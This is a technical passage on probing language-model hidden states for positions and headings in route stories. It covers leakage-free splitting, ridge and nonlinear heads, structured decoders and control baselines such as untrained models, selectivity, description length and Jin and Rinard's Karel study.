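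For a thousand stories of 20 sentences each, saving one hidden state per sentence at all 32 layers of a model takes about 5 gigabytes, if each hidden state has 4,096 numbers stored at two bytes each. The researcher can then train hundreds of heads on the saved states without running the model again, but an error in collecting them affects every head. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) describes a pipeline that inserted the start-of-text marker twice when it ran a Mistral model. The head scored 0.534, where guessing scores 0.5, and both the score and the best layer changed once the duplicate was removed.

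The saved vectors for one layer form a matrix $H$ with one row per stop. The labels form a matrix $Y$ with the same number of rows. For a pose on a plane, $Y$ has four columns: $x$, $y$, $\cos\theta$ and $\sin\theta$.

Before fitting, researchers usually standardise $H$ by subtracting each column's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Most heads train with a penalty on large weights, and an entry that varies little needs a large weight to have much effect. Without standardising, the penalty would favour entries with a wide range, as *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) points out for a model with 2,560 entries per hidden state. Researchers must compute the means and standard deviations from the training stories alone. *REFORMS* (2023), a set of reporting standards for science that uses machine learning, counts normalising training and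 test data together as leakage, where information about the test set reaches the training.

### Splitting by environment

A much larger leak comes from splitting the rows at random. Suppose 80% of all stops go into the training set and the rest into the test set. A test stop in the middle of a route then has a 96% chance that at least one of the stops next to it is in the training set. The hidden states of neighbouring stops come from nearly the same text, so a head with thousands of weights can learn to recognise the story and output the pose of the nearest stop it trained on. Its error would be about one move, even if the hidden states did not encode positions. The head can also learn the map this way. If the mill is at (7, 2) in one story and most of that story's stops are in the training set, the head can learn the mill's coordinates as a fact about that story.

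The effect can be large in other fields. *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift* (2026) cut sensor recordings into windows of 700 samples, so windows that started one sample apart shared 99.86% of their data. Under a random split, increasing the spacing between window starts from 2 samples to 100 lowered the median precision by 0.256, although the wider spacing presumably also left fewer windows to train on.

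Training on the early part of each route and testing on the late part removes only some of the leak. *The frame-level leakage trap* (2026) compared three splits for a network that separates the colours of surfaces from the lighting in film frames. The network scored 17.65 decibels on random frames, 17.28 on later frames from the same scenes and 16.16 on new scenes, so splitting by time closed only about a quarter of the gap between random frames and new scenes. Simmons-Edler and colleagues also split by time. They trained the heads for their foraging networks on the first 75% of each episode and tested them on the rest, so the heads had already seen the arena in which they had to locate the agent.

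A leak can also push the score down. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* used a dataset in which every example comes in two versions with opposite labels. When a random split put one version in the training set and the other in the test set, the head's accuracy at layer 8 was 0.244, far below chance. This happened because each test example closely resembled a training example with the opposite label. Keeping both versions on the same side of the split gave 0.56. A researcher who doubles the data by swapping left and right in every story would create the same problem.

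The safe rule is to keep everything from one map on the same side of the train/test split, including all its stops, all routes across it and all rewordings. Less obvious groupings, such as who produced the data, matter too. *Where or Who?* (2026) re-split a collection of geolocated photographs so that no photographer appeared on both sides, and stories from a few human authors would need to be split by author in the same way.

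A stricter test is to hold out whole regions from training. Gurnee and Tegmark predicted the latitude and longitude of real places. For each place, they measured the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was. For their largest model, this share averaged 0.071 when the training data included other places in the same country and 0.164 when it excluded the whole country. Guessing would give 0.5. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) held out whole continents, and the $R^2$ of heads on two language models fell below zero. This test is demanding because the head has to predict coordinates outside the range it trained on.

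Researchers split the remaining environments into training and validation sets. They use the validation set to choose the layer, the token, the penalty strength and when to stop training, and they use the test set once, at the end. When there are too few environments for three fixed sets, they rotate which environments are in each set. *MotionMEM* (2026) divides a robot's episodes into five groups and predicts each group with a head trained on the other four. It chooses the penalty using a further four-way split within those four groups. It also weights each row by one over the number of rows in its episode, so that long episodes do not dominate the fit.

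### Ridge regression and two-layer heads

The usual first choice is ridge regression, a linear head with a penalty on large weights. It minimises

$$\|Y - HW\|^2 + \lambda\|W\|^2$$

and setting the derivative to zero gives the solution directly:

$$W = (H^{\top}H + \lambda I)^{-1}H^{\top}Y$$

The constant $b$ is the average training pose when the columns of $H$ have mean zero. The penalty is needed because a hidden state may have more entries than there are training rows. Without it, infinitely many choices of $W$ would then fit the training data perfectly, and most would fail on new stories. A larger $\lambda$ shrinks the weights, most strongly along directions in which the hidden states barely vary.

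Ridge regression has no random starting point, learning rate or stopping time, so the same data and penalty $\lambda$ always give the same head. The penalty is the only setting, and Gurnee and Tegmark chose it by leave-one-out validation, which predicts each training row from all the others. That works for a list of separate places, but for routes it repeats the leak between neighbouring stops and tends to pick too small a penalty, so the validation should leave out whole environments.

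A two-layer head adds a set of intermediate units:

$$\hat{y} = W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. With enough units, the head can approximate products, such as ownership times turn on the Othello board, while a linear head can't. The benefit depends on the target. When Gurnee and Tegmark replaced a linear head with one that had 256 ReLU units, $R^2$ rose only from 0.911 to 0.926 for places around the world and fell from 0.359 to 0.312 for places in New York City.

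The grid study of GPT-OSS-20B found a much larger gap. Its heads received a hidden state and the coordinates of one cell, and classified that cell as agent, goal, wall or empty. On 11-by-11 grids, the two-layer head got 75.7% of cells right and the linear head 39.1%. The study interprets this as evidence that the model encodes the grid non-linearly, but the design of the head explains at least part of the gap. A linear head adds separate contributions from the hidden state and the coordinates, so the hidden state changes the "agent" score by the same amount at every cell and can't single out the cell where the agent stands. Such a head would fail even if the model encoded the agent's coordinates linearly. A linear head that outputs the agent's $x$ and $y$ would have been a fairer test.

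### Losses, and position against heading

Squared error works well for predicting coordinates when the positions the head considers plausible are close together. If a hidden state shows only that the walker is in one of two equally likely rooms, the best prediction under squared error is midway between them, possibly inside a wall. A head trained to classify positions into cells can instead put half its probability on each room. Its training loss is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the head gave to the right cell.

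Kendall and Cipolla (2017), in *Geometric loss functions for camera pose regression with deep learning*, describe how sensitive the weight between position and heading errors can be in a network that computes a camera's pose from a photograph. The original loss was

$$L = L_x + \beta L_q$$

where $L_x$ is the position error and $L_q$ the orientation error. Good values of $\beta$ ranged from 120 to 750 indoors and from 250 to 2,000 outdoors, and each trial could take days. Kendall and Cipolla therefore let the training set the weights, through two extra numbers $s_x$ and $s_q$:

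$$L = L_x e^{-s_x} + s_x + L_q e^{-s_q} + s_q$$

For a given position error, the best $s_x$ is $\log L_x$, so the weight on that error becomes $1/L_x$. Substituting the best $s_x$ and $s_q$ gives a loss of $\log L_x + \log L_q$ plus a constant. Cutting the position error by a tenth then lowers the loss as much as cutting the heading error by a tenth, whatever the units. With simulated stories, a head may predict the heading almost exactly. The weight on the heading error then grows without limit, so $s_q$ needs a lower bound.

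In ridge regression, multiplying the heading error by 10 leaves the fitted position unchanged at a given $\lambda$, because each column of $W$ depends only on the matching column of $Y$. The weight matters when the outputs share trainable parts, such as the intermediate units of a two-layer head or, in joint training, the language model itself.

### Heads that attend over many tokens

The heads so far read one hidden state, which the researcher has to choose. An attention head reads all of them and learns which to use:

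$$\alpha_j = \frac{\exp(q^{\top}h_j)}{\sum_k \exp(q^{\top}h_k)}, \qquad \hat{y} = W\sum_j \alpha_j h_j + b$$

The vector $q$, called a query, gives each token a score, and the head takes an average of the hidden states weighted by those scores. *ReLope* (2026), which uses such a head to predict whether a model will answer correctly, starts $q$ near zero. All tokens therefore start with nearly equal weight, and training moves away from a plain average only where that helps. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) uses several queries and adds their outputs.

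This can recover far more than reading a fixed token. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) predicted the final answers of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 to multiple-choice questions. An attention head got 87.98% right and a linear head 31.85%, while the same attention head trained on random labels stayed near chance. But in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), attention heads did consistently worse than plain averaging when one class was rare, probably because the query had few examples to learn which tokens mattered. The same problem could arise with a landmark that a long story mentions once.

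A more basic drawback for poses is that the attention head can add up the moves itself, even if the model never did. If a story gives its moves as compass directions and each hidden state records only the latest move, the average of the hidden states already gives the position up to a scale factor. A head that reads only the hidden state at the current stop can't compute this average.

Attention is also useful for predicting a whole route at once. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* used ten learned queries to predict an agent's next ten actions. Each query predicted one action, and all ten attended to the same three hidden states. The head produced the ten actions together, so it could not base later predictions on earlier ones. With hidden states from just after the model's written reasoning, the best version predicted the next action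 correctly in 66.5% of cases. Hidden states from before the reasoning were better for predicting the first five actions, getting all five right in 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% for random guessing.

### Decoders with transition rules

The decoders in *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations* (Liu, 2026) include rules about how a world changes from one moment to the next. Liu used stories from bAbI, a set of simple synthetic reasoning tasks. In these stories, four people walk between six rooms and pick up and put down three objects. If Mary picks up the milk in the kitchen and goes to the garden, the milk moves too, although the sentence about the garden doesn't mention it. If she then puts it down and leaves, it stays in the garden.

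A simulator labelled every sentence with each person's room, each object's holder and each object's room, with "unknown" and "nobody" as possible labels. Its labels agreed with all 11,000 of the dataset's answers about objects' current locations. After removing duplicates, Liu split the data by story into 2,800 for training, 400 for validation and 1,200 for testing. The decoders read the layer 14 hidden state of a frozen Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at each sentence's final punctuation mark.

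The simplest decoders treat each sentence separately. The others are conditional random fields, which score a whole sequence of states $y_1, \dots, y_T$ for one person or object:

$$s(y,h) = \pi(y_1) + u_1(y_1) + \sum_{t=2}^{T}\left[u_t(y_t) + B_t(y_{t-1},y_t) + A(y_{t-1},y_t)\right]$$

$u_t(y_t)$ measures how well the hidden state at sentence $t$ fits a state such as "Mary is in the garden", and $\pi$ scores the starting state. The matrix $A$ holds a fixed score for every possible transition and mainly reflects the tendency of people and objects to stay where they are. $B_t$ adjusts these scores using the current hidden state, so a sentence about Mary walking can raise the scores for her changing rooms and for everyone else staying put. A sequence's probability is $\exp(s)$ divided by the sum of $\exp(s)$ over all possible sequences. A 22-sentence story allows about $4 \times 10^{18}$ sequences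 of rooms for one person, but a step-by-step calculation sums over them in only about a thousand operations.

Liu's other addition was to break the problem into intermediate states. Some decoders trained directly on the objects' rooms. Others trained on people's rooms $P$ and objects' holders $H$, and a fixed rule then computed each object's room $O$:

$$\hat{O}_{o,t} = \begin{cases}\hat{P}_{\hat{H}_{o,t},\,t} & \text{if someone holds } o\\ \hat{O}_{o,t-1} & \text{if nobody does}\end{cases}$$

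The results below are for decoding which room each object is in. "Whole stories" is the share of stories in which the decoder got every object right after every sentence. "Two-layer" decoders read one sentence at a time, while the BiLSTM (a recurrent network that runs both forwards and backwards) and the small transformer read the whole story.

| Trained on | Decoder | Accuracy | Whole stories |
|---|---|---|---|
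| Objects' rooms | Linear, no transitions | 42.0% | 0.0% |
| Objects' rooms | Two-layer, sentence-dependent transitions | 51.5% | 1.7% |
| Objects' rooms | BiLSTM, no transitions | 58.1% | 1.0% |
| Objects' rooms | Transformer, sentence-dependent transitions | 77.5% | 24.2% |
| People's rooms and holders | Two-layer, no transitions | 46.2% | 0.1% |
| People's rooms and holders | Two-layer, fixed transitions | 67.4% | 3.5% |
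| People's rooms and holders | Two-layer, sentence-dependent transitions | 98.1% | 82.8% |
| People's rooms and holders | BiLSTM, no transitions | 99.6% | 92.3% |
| People's rooms and holders | BiLSTM, sentence-dependent transitions | 99.5% | 93.3% |

The two-layer decoder needed both intermediate states and transitions. It reached 46.2% with only intermediate states and 51.5% with only transitions. In the intermediate predictions, adding sentence-dependent transitions raised accuracy from 50.9% to 98.7% on people's rooms and from 74.6% to 99.4% on holders. The comparison with the direct decoders is less controlled, because the decoders with intermediate states also had more labels per sentence, about twice as many weights and a rule that Liu wrote by hand.

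The errors cluster in a few stories, as one would expect when a missed pick-up or move stays wrong until a later event corrects it. A story of average length has 47 sentences and therefore 141 object labels. If errors were independent, 98.1% label accuracy would give a perfect record in only about 7% of such stories, but whole-story accuracy was 82.8%.

These high scores are weak evidence about the language model. Liu replaced the hidden states with the input vectors of the current sentence's words, before any layer had processed them, and the best two-layer decoder still reached 98.5%. It needed each sentence only to identify who had moved or picked something up, and it kept track of earlier events in its own memory. Hidden states from a model with half a billion parameters also worked as well as those from one with seven billion (98.0% and 98.1%). The 50.9% score for people's rooms without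 transitions is better evidence about the model, because that decoder has no memory and can use only what it can read from a single hidden state. This score suggests that a small head can't reliably read where everyone is from the hidden state at the end of a sentence, at least at that layer and token.

Other structured heads are possible. In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2025) aim to read out logical statements such as "WorksAs(Greg, nurse)", a form that would also suit "Holds(Mary, milk)". For coordinates, the natural transition rule is dead reckoning. *PoseVLN* (2026), a jointly trained navigation system, predicts a change of pose from a hidden state and combines it with the current pose by a fixed formula, so a decoder like this needs only the latest move from the model.

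### Decoding from the past alone

To find the most probable sequence, Liu's main decoders use the whole story, so a later sentence can change the answer for an earlier one. Liu also tested a filtered version that stops at the current sentence. It computes the probability of each state from the hidden states up to sentence $t$, then updates each object's room without committing to a single holder:

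$$q_t(\ell) = p(H_t = \text{nobody})\,q_{t-1}(\ell) + \sum_{p}p(H_t = p)\,p(P_{p,t} = \ell)$$

Here $q_t(\ell)$ is the probability that the object is in room $\ell$. The first term covers the case where nobody holds the object and it stays in its old room, and the sum covers each person who might be carrying it. The formula treats holders and rooms as independent, which is an approximation. The filtered two-layer decoder reached 97.3%, compared with 98.0% when the same update used probabilities from the whole story. Later text adds little because bAbI stories state every move explicitly.

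In other stories, using later sentences could add a lot. The traveller who loses count of steps while wandering can't know the right position until the well turns up one step ahead. A decoder that reads that later sentence can correct the earlier poses. Its accuracy then measures how well the finished story determines the route, which is useful for reconstructing a journey but doesn't show what the model's hidden states contained along the way. The BiLSTM's 99.6% is not comparable with the filtered 97.3% for the same reason, since a BiLSTM's scores for each sentence already depend on later ones, and filtering its output would not change that.

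Even a filtered decoder combines hidden states from every earlier sentence. To test whether the model itself has carried the position forward, the head should read only the hidden state at the current stop.

### Common faults

For a multi-word name, the last token's hidden state works better than the average over all the name's tokens, because only the last token's vector can reflect the whole name. After the same opening words, for example, the vector at "San" is identical for San Francisco and San Diego. At the model's input, the average is better, because no token has yet received information from the others and the last one may be only a word fragment. Barenholtz used heads to predict the years in which historical figures died from the hidden states of Llama-2-7B. $R^2$ was 0.31 for the input vector of the name's last token, 0.52 for the average of the name's input vectors and 0.78 for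 the last token at the chosen layer. The layers' gain is 0.47 when measured from the last token's input vector, but measuring from the input average gives a fairer figure of 0.26.

Choosing the layer on the test data inflates the score. Suppose all 32 layers are equally good and their test scores differ only by independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.02. The best score will then be about 0.04 too high on average. The bias is smaller in practice because neighbouring layers have similar hidden states, but trying several tokens and penalties as well increases it. *HIVE-Bench* (2026) stops training at the lowest error on its held-out episodes and labels the result a validation error. Barenholtz chose layers on validation data or fixed one in advance at 60% of the model's depth. Comparisons between models also require the same procedure for every model. In *The Evaluation Protocol Determines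 the Result*, Singh (2026) found position scores between 0.9305 and 0.9974 in the training logs of several image encoders, but the scores differed by only 0.0006 when the encoders were all scored with one procedure on the same images.

A shortage of environments is the hardest fault to notice, because the dataset can still have many rows. Ten maps with a thousand stops each give ten thousand rows, but a head with thousands of weights can learn to tell ten maps apart. In Liu's study, the best two-layer decoder reached 81.5% with 280 training stories, 93.0% with 700, 96.8% with 1,400 and 98.1% with 2,800. The hidden states came from the same model each time, so a researcher who stopped at 280 stories would have blamed the model for errors caused by too little training data. Plotting accuracy against the number of environments shows whether it is still rising. The test set also needs enough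 maps. If accuracy varies between maps with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the average over 20 test maps has a standard error of about 2 points, and adding more stops on the same 20 maps will hardly reduce it.

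## Ruling out that the head or the input did the work

Clean data and a careful split leave a more basic problem. The text determines the true pose, so a head that can recover the words may also be able to work out the pose. The walk past the fountain, the kiosk and the bench shows how little this takes. Write the heading as a pair of numbers, with (0, 1) for north. "Turn right" then changes $(a, b)$ to $(b, -a)$, and "forward $d$" adds $d$ times the heading to the position:

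| Words | Heading | Position |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | (0, 1) | (0, 0) |
| forward 2 | (0, 1) | (0, 2) |
| turn right | (1, 0) | (0, 2) |
| forward 3 | (1, 0) | (3, 2) |
| turn right | (0, −1) | (3, 2) |
| forward 2 | (0, −1) | (3, 0) |

Two rules and four stored numbers are enough to compute the poses. A head that receives the hidden states of all the tokens could learn these rules from its training stories and output perfect poses, even if the language model had only kept the words distinguishable. Liu's decoders came close to doing this when they tracked people and objects from input vectors alone.

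### What a single hidden state leaves to the head

Researchers usually give the head only the hidden state at the current stop. That vector records far more than the latest instruction ("turn right, forward 2"), which alone would not be enough for any head to find the position. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that two different prompts almost never lead to the same hidden state at the last token.

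The proof treats the squared distance between the two hidden states as a function of the model's weights. A transformer consists of very smooth (real-analytic) operations, so this distance is either zero for every choice of weights or zero only on a set that random weights have zero probability of landing in. It can't be zero for every choice, because one can choose weights that make the last token attend to the first word where the prompts differ. Random starting weights therefore fall outside the set with probability one, and gradient descent never moves them into it. The result can fail if rounding merges nearby values or if two words share the same input vector. Nikolaou and colleagues also ran billions of tests on six language models and found no two prompts with the same hidden state.

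Recovering the words is harder. Their algorithm rebuilds the prompt one token at a time, running the model on candidate tokens until a hidden state matches, and it needs the hidden state at every position. They leave efficient recovery from only the last hidden state to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) also attributes the difficulty to the computation, since the answer is unique. A small head can't rerun the language model, so limiting it to one vector does restrict it, but only by making the words hard to extract.

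Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that a sufficiently expressive head with enough data can learn any task from an encoding that loses no information. Some head could therefore decode the pose from almost every language model's hidden states, so finding one is not evidence of a map. The evidence has to come from comparisons in which the same kind of head does worse with something other than the trained model's hidden states.

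### Constant guesses and text-only baselines

The simplest comparison is a predictor that ignores the story and always outputs the average training pose. $R^2$ already includes this baseline, but trajectory error and accuracy don't. A better version outputs the average pose for each step number. Beating it also rules out the possibility that the head has only learned, for example, how far walkers tend to be from the gate after ten sentences.

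The next baseline is a predictor that uses the text but not the model. It is useful only if it is about as simple as the head, because a complete dead-reckoning program would make no errors and no head could beat it. For a linear head, the baseline could be a linear predictor fitted to word counts. Take the stories "forward 3, turn right, forward 1" and "forward 1, turn right, forward 3", both starting at (0, 0) facing north. They end at (1, 3) and (3, 1), but their word counts are identical, so the predictor must give the same answer for both. The best compromise is (2, 2), which is 1.41 off for each. If a linear head on hidden states separates the two stories, the model has at least combined the words with their order.

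Counts are too weak a baseline if every story has the same shape. When the turn always comes between two moves, the final $x$ is the second number in the text and $y$ is the first. A linear predictor that receives each word with its position in the story could then predict both coordinates perfectly. A linear head's success therefore means little unless the number and placement of turns vary.

Liang, Cheng and Wajid (2026), in *Decodable but Not Actionable*, ran baselines of this kind on eight language models reading technical drawings in text form. Each text listed shapes and their numerical parameters, and a linear head classified the relation between two shapes, such as parallel or tangent. The score was macro-F1, which balances false alarms against misses and counts every class equally. Heads on the trained models scored between 0.678 and 0.720, where uniform guessing gives 0.125. A linear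 classifier on the raw numbers reached only 0.372, but boosted decision trees on the same numbers reached about 0.70. The models therefore added no information that the trees couldn't find in the numbers, but they made that information readable by a linear head. We can hope for the same kind of result from a pose head.

### The model's own input vectors

A hand-made text baseline may lack information that the model's input word vectors already contain. These vectors reflect what words mean, and for real place names they carry some geography. Training the same head on these vectors, before any layer has processed them, shows what the layers add.

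In a model that doesn't add position information at the input, every full stop has the same input vector, so a head that reads only this vector can do no better than predict the average pose. A head that reads almost any hidden state would beat that. A fairer comparison gives the head the average of all input vectors so far. A more demanding one gives it the vectors of the last few instructions in order.

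*Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA* (Molinari, Nevali and colleagues, 2025) used this baseline on a robot-control model with seven billion parameters. Heads trained on the hidden states at one moment predicted how the average of the model's input vectors for the image would change 1, 3, 10 or 30 steps later. Predicting the later scene itself would have been too easy, because successive frames are nearly the same. The best head on hidden states predicted the change better than the best head on input vectors in every comparison. Part of this advantage may come from selection, since the best hidden-state head was chosen from candidates across several layers, some of which also received the input vectors. Averaging also discards where things are in the image, so an early layer could improve the prediction just by moving that information into the average.

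### Untrained copies of the model

An untrained copy has the same architecture as the model but random weights. It still passes information about the words between tokens and mixes it in thousands of arbitrary ways, and a linear head can sometimes find a useful mixture. Liang and colleagues found that this accounted for most of the apparent success on their second task, which was to classify a whole drawing as having too few constraints, just enough or too many. Heads on trained models scored 0.718 to 0.739, and heads on untrained copies scored 0.676 to 0.690. For relations between two shapes, training the model raised the score much more, by 0.174 to 0.220.

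In *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*, Luo, Mok and Love use untrained networks to question claims about maps in the brain. Neuroscientists have found cells in and around the hippocampus that are active at particular places, near walls or when an animal faces a particular way, and many take them to be the basis of an internal map. Luo, Mok and Love looked for the same patterns of activity in networks built to name objects in photographs. They moved a simulated agent over a 17-by-17 grid of locations in a virtual laboratory, took 24 views at each, and passed the images through trained and untrained versions of three kinds of network.

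Linear heads trained on 30% of the locations predicted the agent's position, heading and distance from the nearest wall at the remaining locations. Their errors were far lower than those from guessing randomly or always guessing the centre, even when the networks had random weights. Many units also met the usual criteria for place, direction or border cells. Removing the units with the strongest spatial patterns barely affected the heads' accuracy, while removing the units with the largest weights in the head reduced it more. Luo, Mok and Love conclude that such units arise in any sufficiently complex system and needn't have a special role in navigation.

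The likely reason is that views from neighbouring spots look alike, and random layers preserve enough of that similarity for a head to interpolate between the locations it trained on. All the views came from one room, so the head could learn what that room looks like from each place. Testing the head on environments it had not trained on would have been much harder, and one reviewer of the paper suspected that distinctive edges on the walls made the task unusually easy.

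Another reviewer objected that decoding position from a large number of units is a weak test, and that a null model counts against real data only if the data do no better than the model. The authors replied that they meant their networks as a null hypothesis, not a theory of the brain. The reviewer's point limits what the study shows about animals, but we can apply it to language models, where an untrained copy is easy to make and score. A unit that is active whenever the walker is near the mill, or a head that locates the walker to within a step, is evidence of a learned map only to the extent that it does better than the same test on the untrained copy.

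This null model is weaker for text than for images. Two lists of moves can end at places one step apart and share hardly any words, so similarity between inputs is much less help in predicting location. If the story describes the scenery at every stop, input similarity again helps predict location.

Even if the head predicts better from the trained model than from the untrained copy, it could still be doing the dead reckoning itself, because training might only have made the earlier words easier to extract. Ruling this out requires some measure of what the head itself can compute.

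### Random labels and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang measure it with a control task, which has random answers that only the head can have learned. They worked with parts of speech in English sentences and with ELMo, a recurrent language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it the same wherever the word occurred. If "dog" happened to get the tag for verbs, the right answer for "dog" was always "verb". A head can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

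$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

| Head | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Two-layer, 1,000 intermediate units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Two-layer, 10 intermediate units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The first two heads look equally good on the real tags, but the larger one can memorise almost anything. Cutting it to ten units lowers its accuracy by 0.1 points on the real task and 12 points on the random one. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, was the most popular way to restrain such heads, but it did not reliably raise selectivity.

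Selectivity also showed a larger difference between trained and untrained networks than accuracy did. A linear head scored 96.6% on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% on an untrained recurrent network fed with ELMo's word vectors, but selectivity was 31.4 for the trained layer and 20.6 for the untrained one. The head on the untrained network could apparently rely on recognising words, while ELMo's second layer made words harder to identify without doing the same for parts of speech.

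This reasoning assumes that the control score measures only the head. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy dropped substantially when the researchers replaced a trained model with a random one, so the score also depends on the hidden states. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is too easy to be a good measure, because a lookup table with no trained weights can solve it for every word in the training set.

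Routes pose a larger difficulty, because a pose head might compute the position rather than memorise it. If each instruction had a fixed random position, so that the answer after "turn right, forward 3" was always (5, 1), a low score would show that the head can't memorise such pairs, but it might still be able to add up moves. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, treats high selectivity as a sign that the hidden states genuinely encode the property. That is too strong for any property that can be calculated from the words.

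Some researchers shuffle the labels across examples instead, which is a weaker check. Shuffling breaks the link between input and label, so every head falls to chance on new data. In Liang and colleagues' study, heads trained on shuffled relations scored about 0.12, which is chance level. Shuffling rules out leaks and lucky fits, but it can't show whether a head reads the answer from the hidden states or computes it itself.

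### Description length

A head that only has to read coordinates off the hidden states should need few training examples and a simple rule. If it has to recover the words and do the dead reckoning itself, it should need many more examples, even if it ends up equally accurate. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) gives a way to measure this difference in bits.

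Suppose a sender and a receiver both have the hidden states, but only the sender has the labels. The sender transmits a first small block of labels without any compression. Both then train the same head on that block, and the sender uses its predictions to compress the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue. With $K$ possible labels, $B$ blocks and $n$ labels in the first block, the total length is

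$$L = n\log_2 K+\sum_{b=2}^{B}\;\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{block } b}\log_2\frac{1}{q_b(y_j\mid h_j)}$$

where $q_b(y_j\mid h_j)$ is the probability that the head trained on all blocks before block $b$ gives to the right label $y_j$. On an eight-by-eight grid, an uncompressed position costs six bits. Once the head puts a probability of one half on the right cell, it costs one. A head that learns quickly saves bits on most of the data, so $L$ rewards both accuracy and ease of learning. Voita and Titov also compute a second version, which adds the cost of sending the head's weights to the cost of the labels, and the two agree.

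They repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment with a three-layer head. On ELMo's first layer, the head got 97.5% of real tags right and 91.9% of random ones. The description lengths were much further apart, at 96 kilobits for the real tags and 515 for the random ones. Without compression, the tags take about 5,100 kilobits. On the word vectors below that layer, accuracy was higher for the random tags (96.3% against 93.7%), which makes selectivity negative, but the real tags still took fewer bits (173 kilobits against 302). Description length also gave stable results across ten heads of different sizes and depths, whereas comparisons based on accuracy changed with the head.

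For poses, each block should consist of whole maps, or leakage between neighbouring stops will make the head seem to learn faster than it does. A short description doesn't show where the regularity came from. If stories give every move as a compass direction, word counts will also give a short description of positions. So the number of bits needed with the trained model's hidden states should be compared with the number needed with its input vectors and with an untrained copy's hidden states.

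### A language model that writes programs for a robot

*Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (Jin and Rinard, 2023) addresses the possibility that the head does the dead reckoning, using a task close to reading a route. The task uses Karel, a teaching language in which short programs steer a robot around an eight-by-eight grid with obstacles. The robot can move forward one space, turn left, turn right, put down a marker or pick one up. It stays where it is if an obstacle blocks its move.

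Jin and Rinard generated 500,000 random programs, each with six to ten commands for a robot on a grid. Each training text showed five grids before the program ran, the same five grids afterwards, and then the program. The texts never showed where the robot was partway through a program. They trained a transformer with 350 million parameters from scratch to predict the next token of these texts. By the end of training, the model wrote a correct program for 92.4% of new sets of grids.

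As the model wrote each command, Jin and Rinard took its hidden state and averaged it over all layers. They trained heads to predict from this average which way the robot faced after the command, how far it was from its starting point, and whether it faced an obstacle. The geometric mean of the three accuracies was 63.2 for a linear head, 79.1 for a two-layer head and 82.3 for a three-layer head.

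The three-layer head's accuracy on position fell steadily from 93.3% after one command to 62.9% after eight, as expected if errors accumulate along the route. The high early accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because only one of the five commands changes the robot's position. If all five were equally common, guessing "still at the start" would be right at least 80% of the time after the first command. The linear head scored 85.0% at that point. However, the model can't have recalled the early states from its training texts, because no program in them ended before the sixth command.

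The heads could also predict where the robot would be after commands the model had not yet written. For comparison, Jin and Rinard took the robot's true state after the current command and assumed it would not change. This guess scored 75.6 two commands ahead, compared with 77.3 for the three-layer head. One command ahead, the guess scored 83.9 and beat all three heads, but it had the advantage of starting from the true state.

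### Changing what the commands mean

Jin and Rinard describe two explanations for these scores. The model might represent the robot's state, or its hidden states might hold only the starting grids and a list of the commands so far, which they call a syntactic record, and the head might have learned to run the program. Random labels can't distinguish between these explanations, because they destroy the command-by-command structure that such a head would use.

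Jin and Rinard therefore changed the meanings of the commands and ran the same programs again to get new poses. They then trained new heads to predict these poses from the original hidden states. If the hidden states encode only the list of commands, the new poses should be as easy to predict as the old ones. The new poses should be harder to predict if the hidden states encode the robot's original poses.

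| Command as written | Original meaning | Flipped | Scrambled ("adversarial") |
|---|---|---|---|
| move | move | move | turn left |
| turnRight | turn right | turn left | move |
| turnLeft | turn left | turn right | turn right |
| putMarker | put marker | put marker | turn left |
| pickMarker | pick up marker | pick up marker | turn right |

For example, suppose a robot starts at (0, 0), facing north with no obstacles, and runs the program "move, turnRight, move, move". Under the original meanings it ends at (2, 1) facing east, and under the flipped meanings it ends at (−2, 1) facing west. Under the scrambled meanings it turns to face west, moves to (−1, 0) and turns left twice, ending up facing east.

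The scores for the robot's current state were:

| Head | Original | Flipped | Scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| Two-layer | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| Three-layer | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

Every head did best with the original meanings, and Jin and Rinard reject the hypothesis that the hidden states record only syntax. The method also revealed a false positive early in training, when the model wrote very repetitive programs, at one point nothing but nine pickMarker commands. The heads could score well then because there was so little to learn, but the gap between their scores on the original and flipped meanings was close to zero.

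The table also shows how much a head can do by itself. A three-layer head scored 76.1 for a world whose rules played no part in the model's training. For the robot's state two commands earlier, it scored 85.4 with the original meanings and 83.1 with the scrambled ones. The evidence about the model comes from the gaps between original and scrambled scores, and the raw scores greatly overstate that evidence.

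The gaps are also hard to interpret, because the scrambled world may itself be harder to track. Four of its five commands turn the robot, compared with two in the original, so the robot's heading would be harder to track even from a plain list of commands. In an additional experiment that fits this explanation, Jin and Rinard replaced the five final grids with empty ones and fed the model the reference programs. The linear head's score for heading then fell by up to 25 points under the scrambled meanings, while its score for position fell by at most 6.

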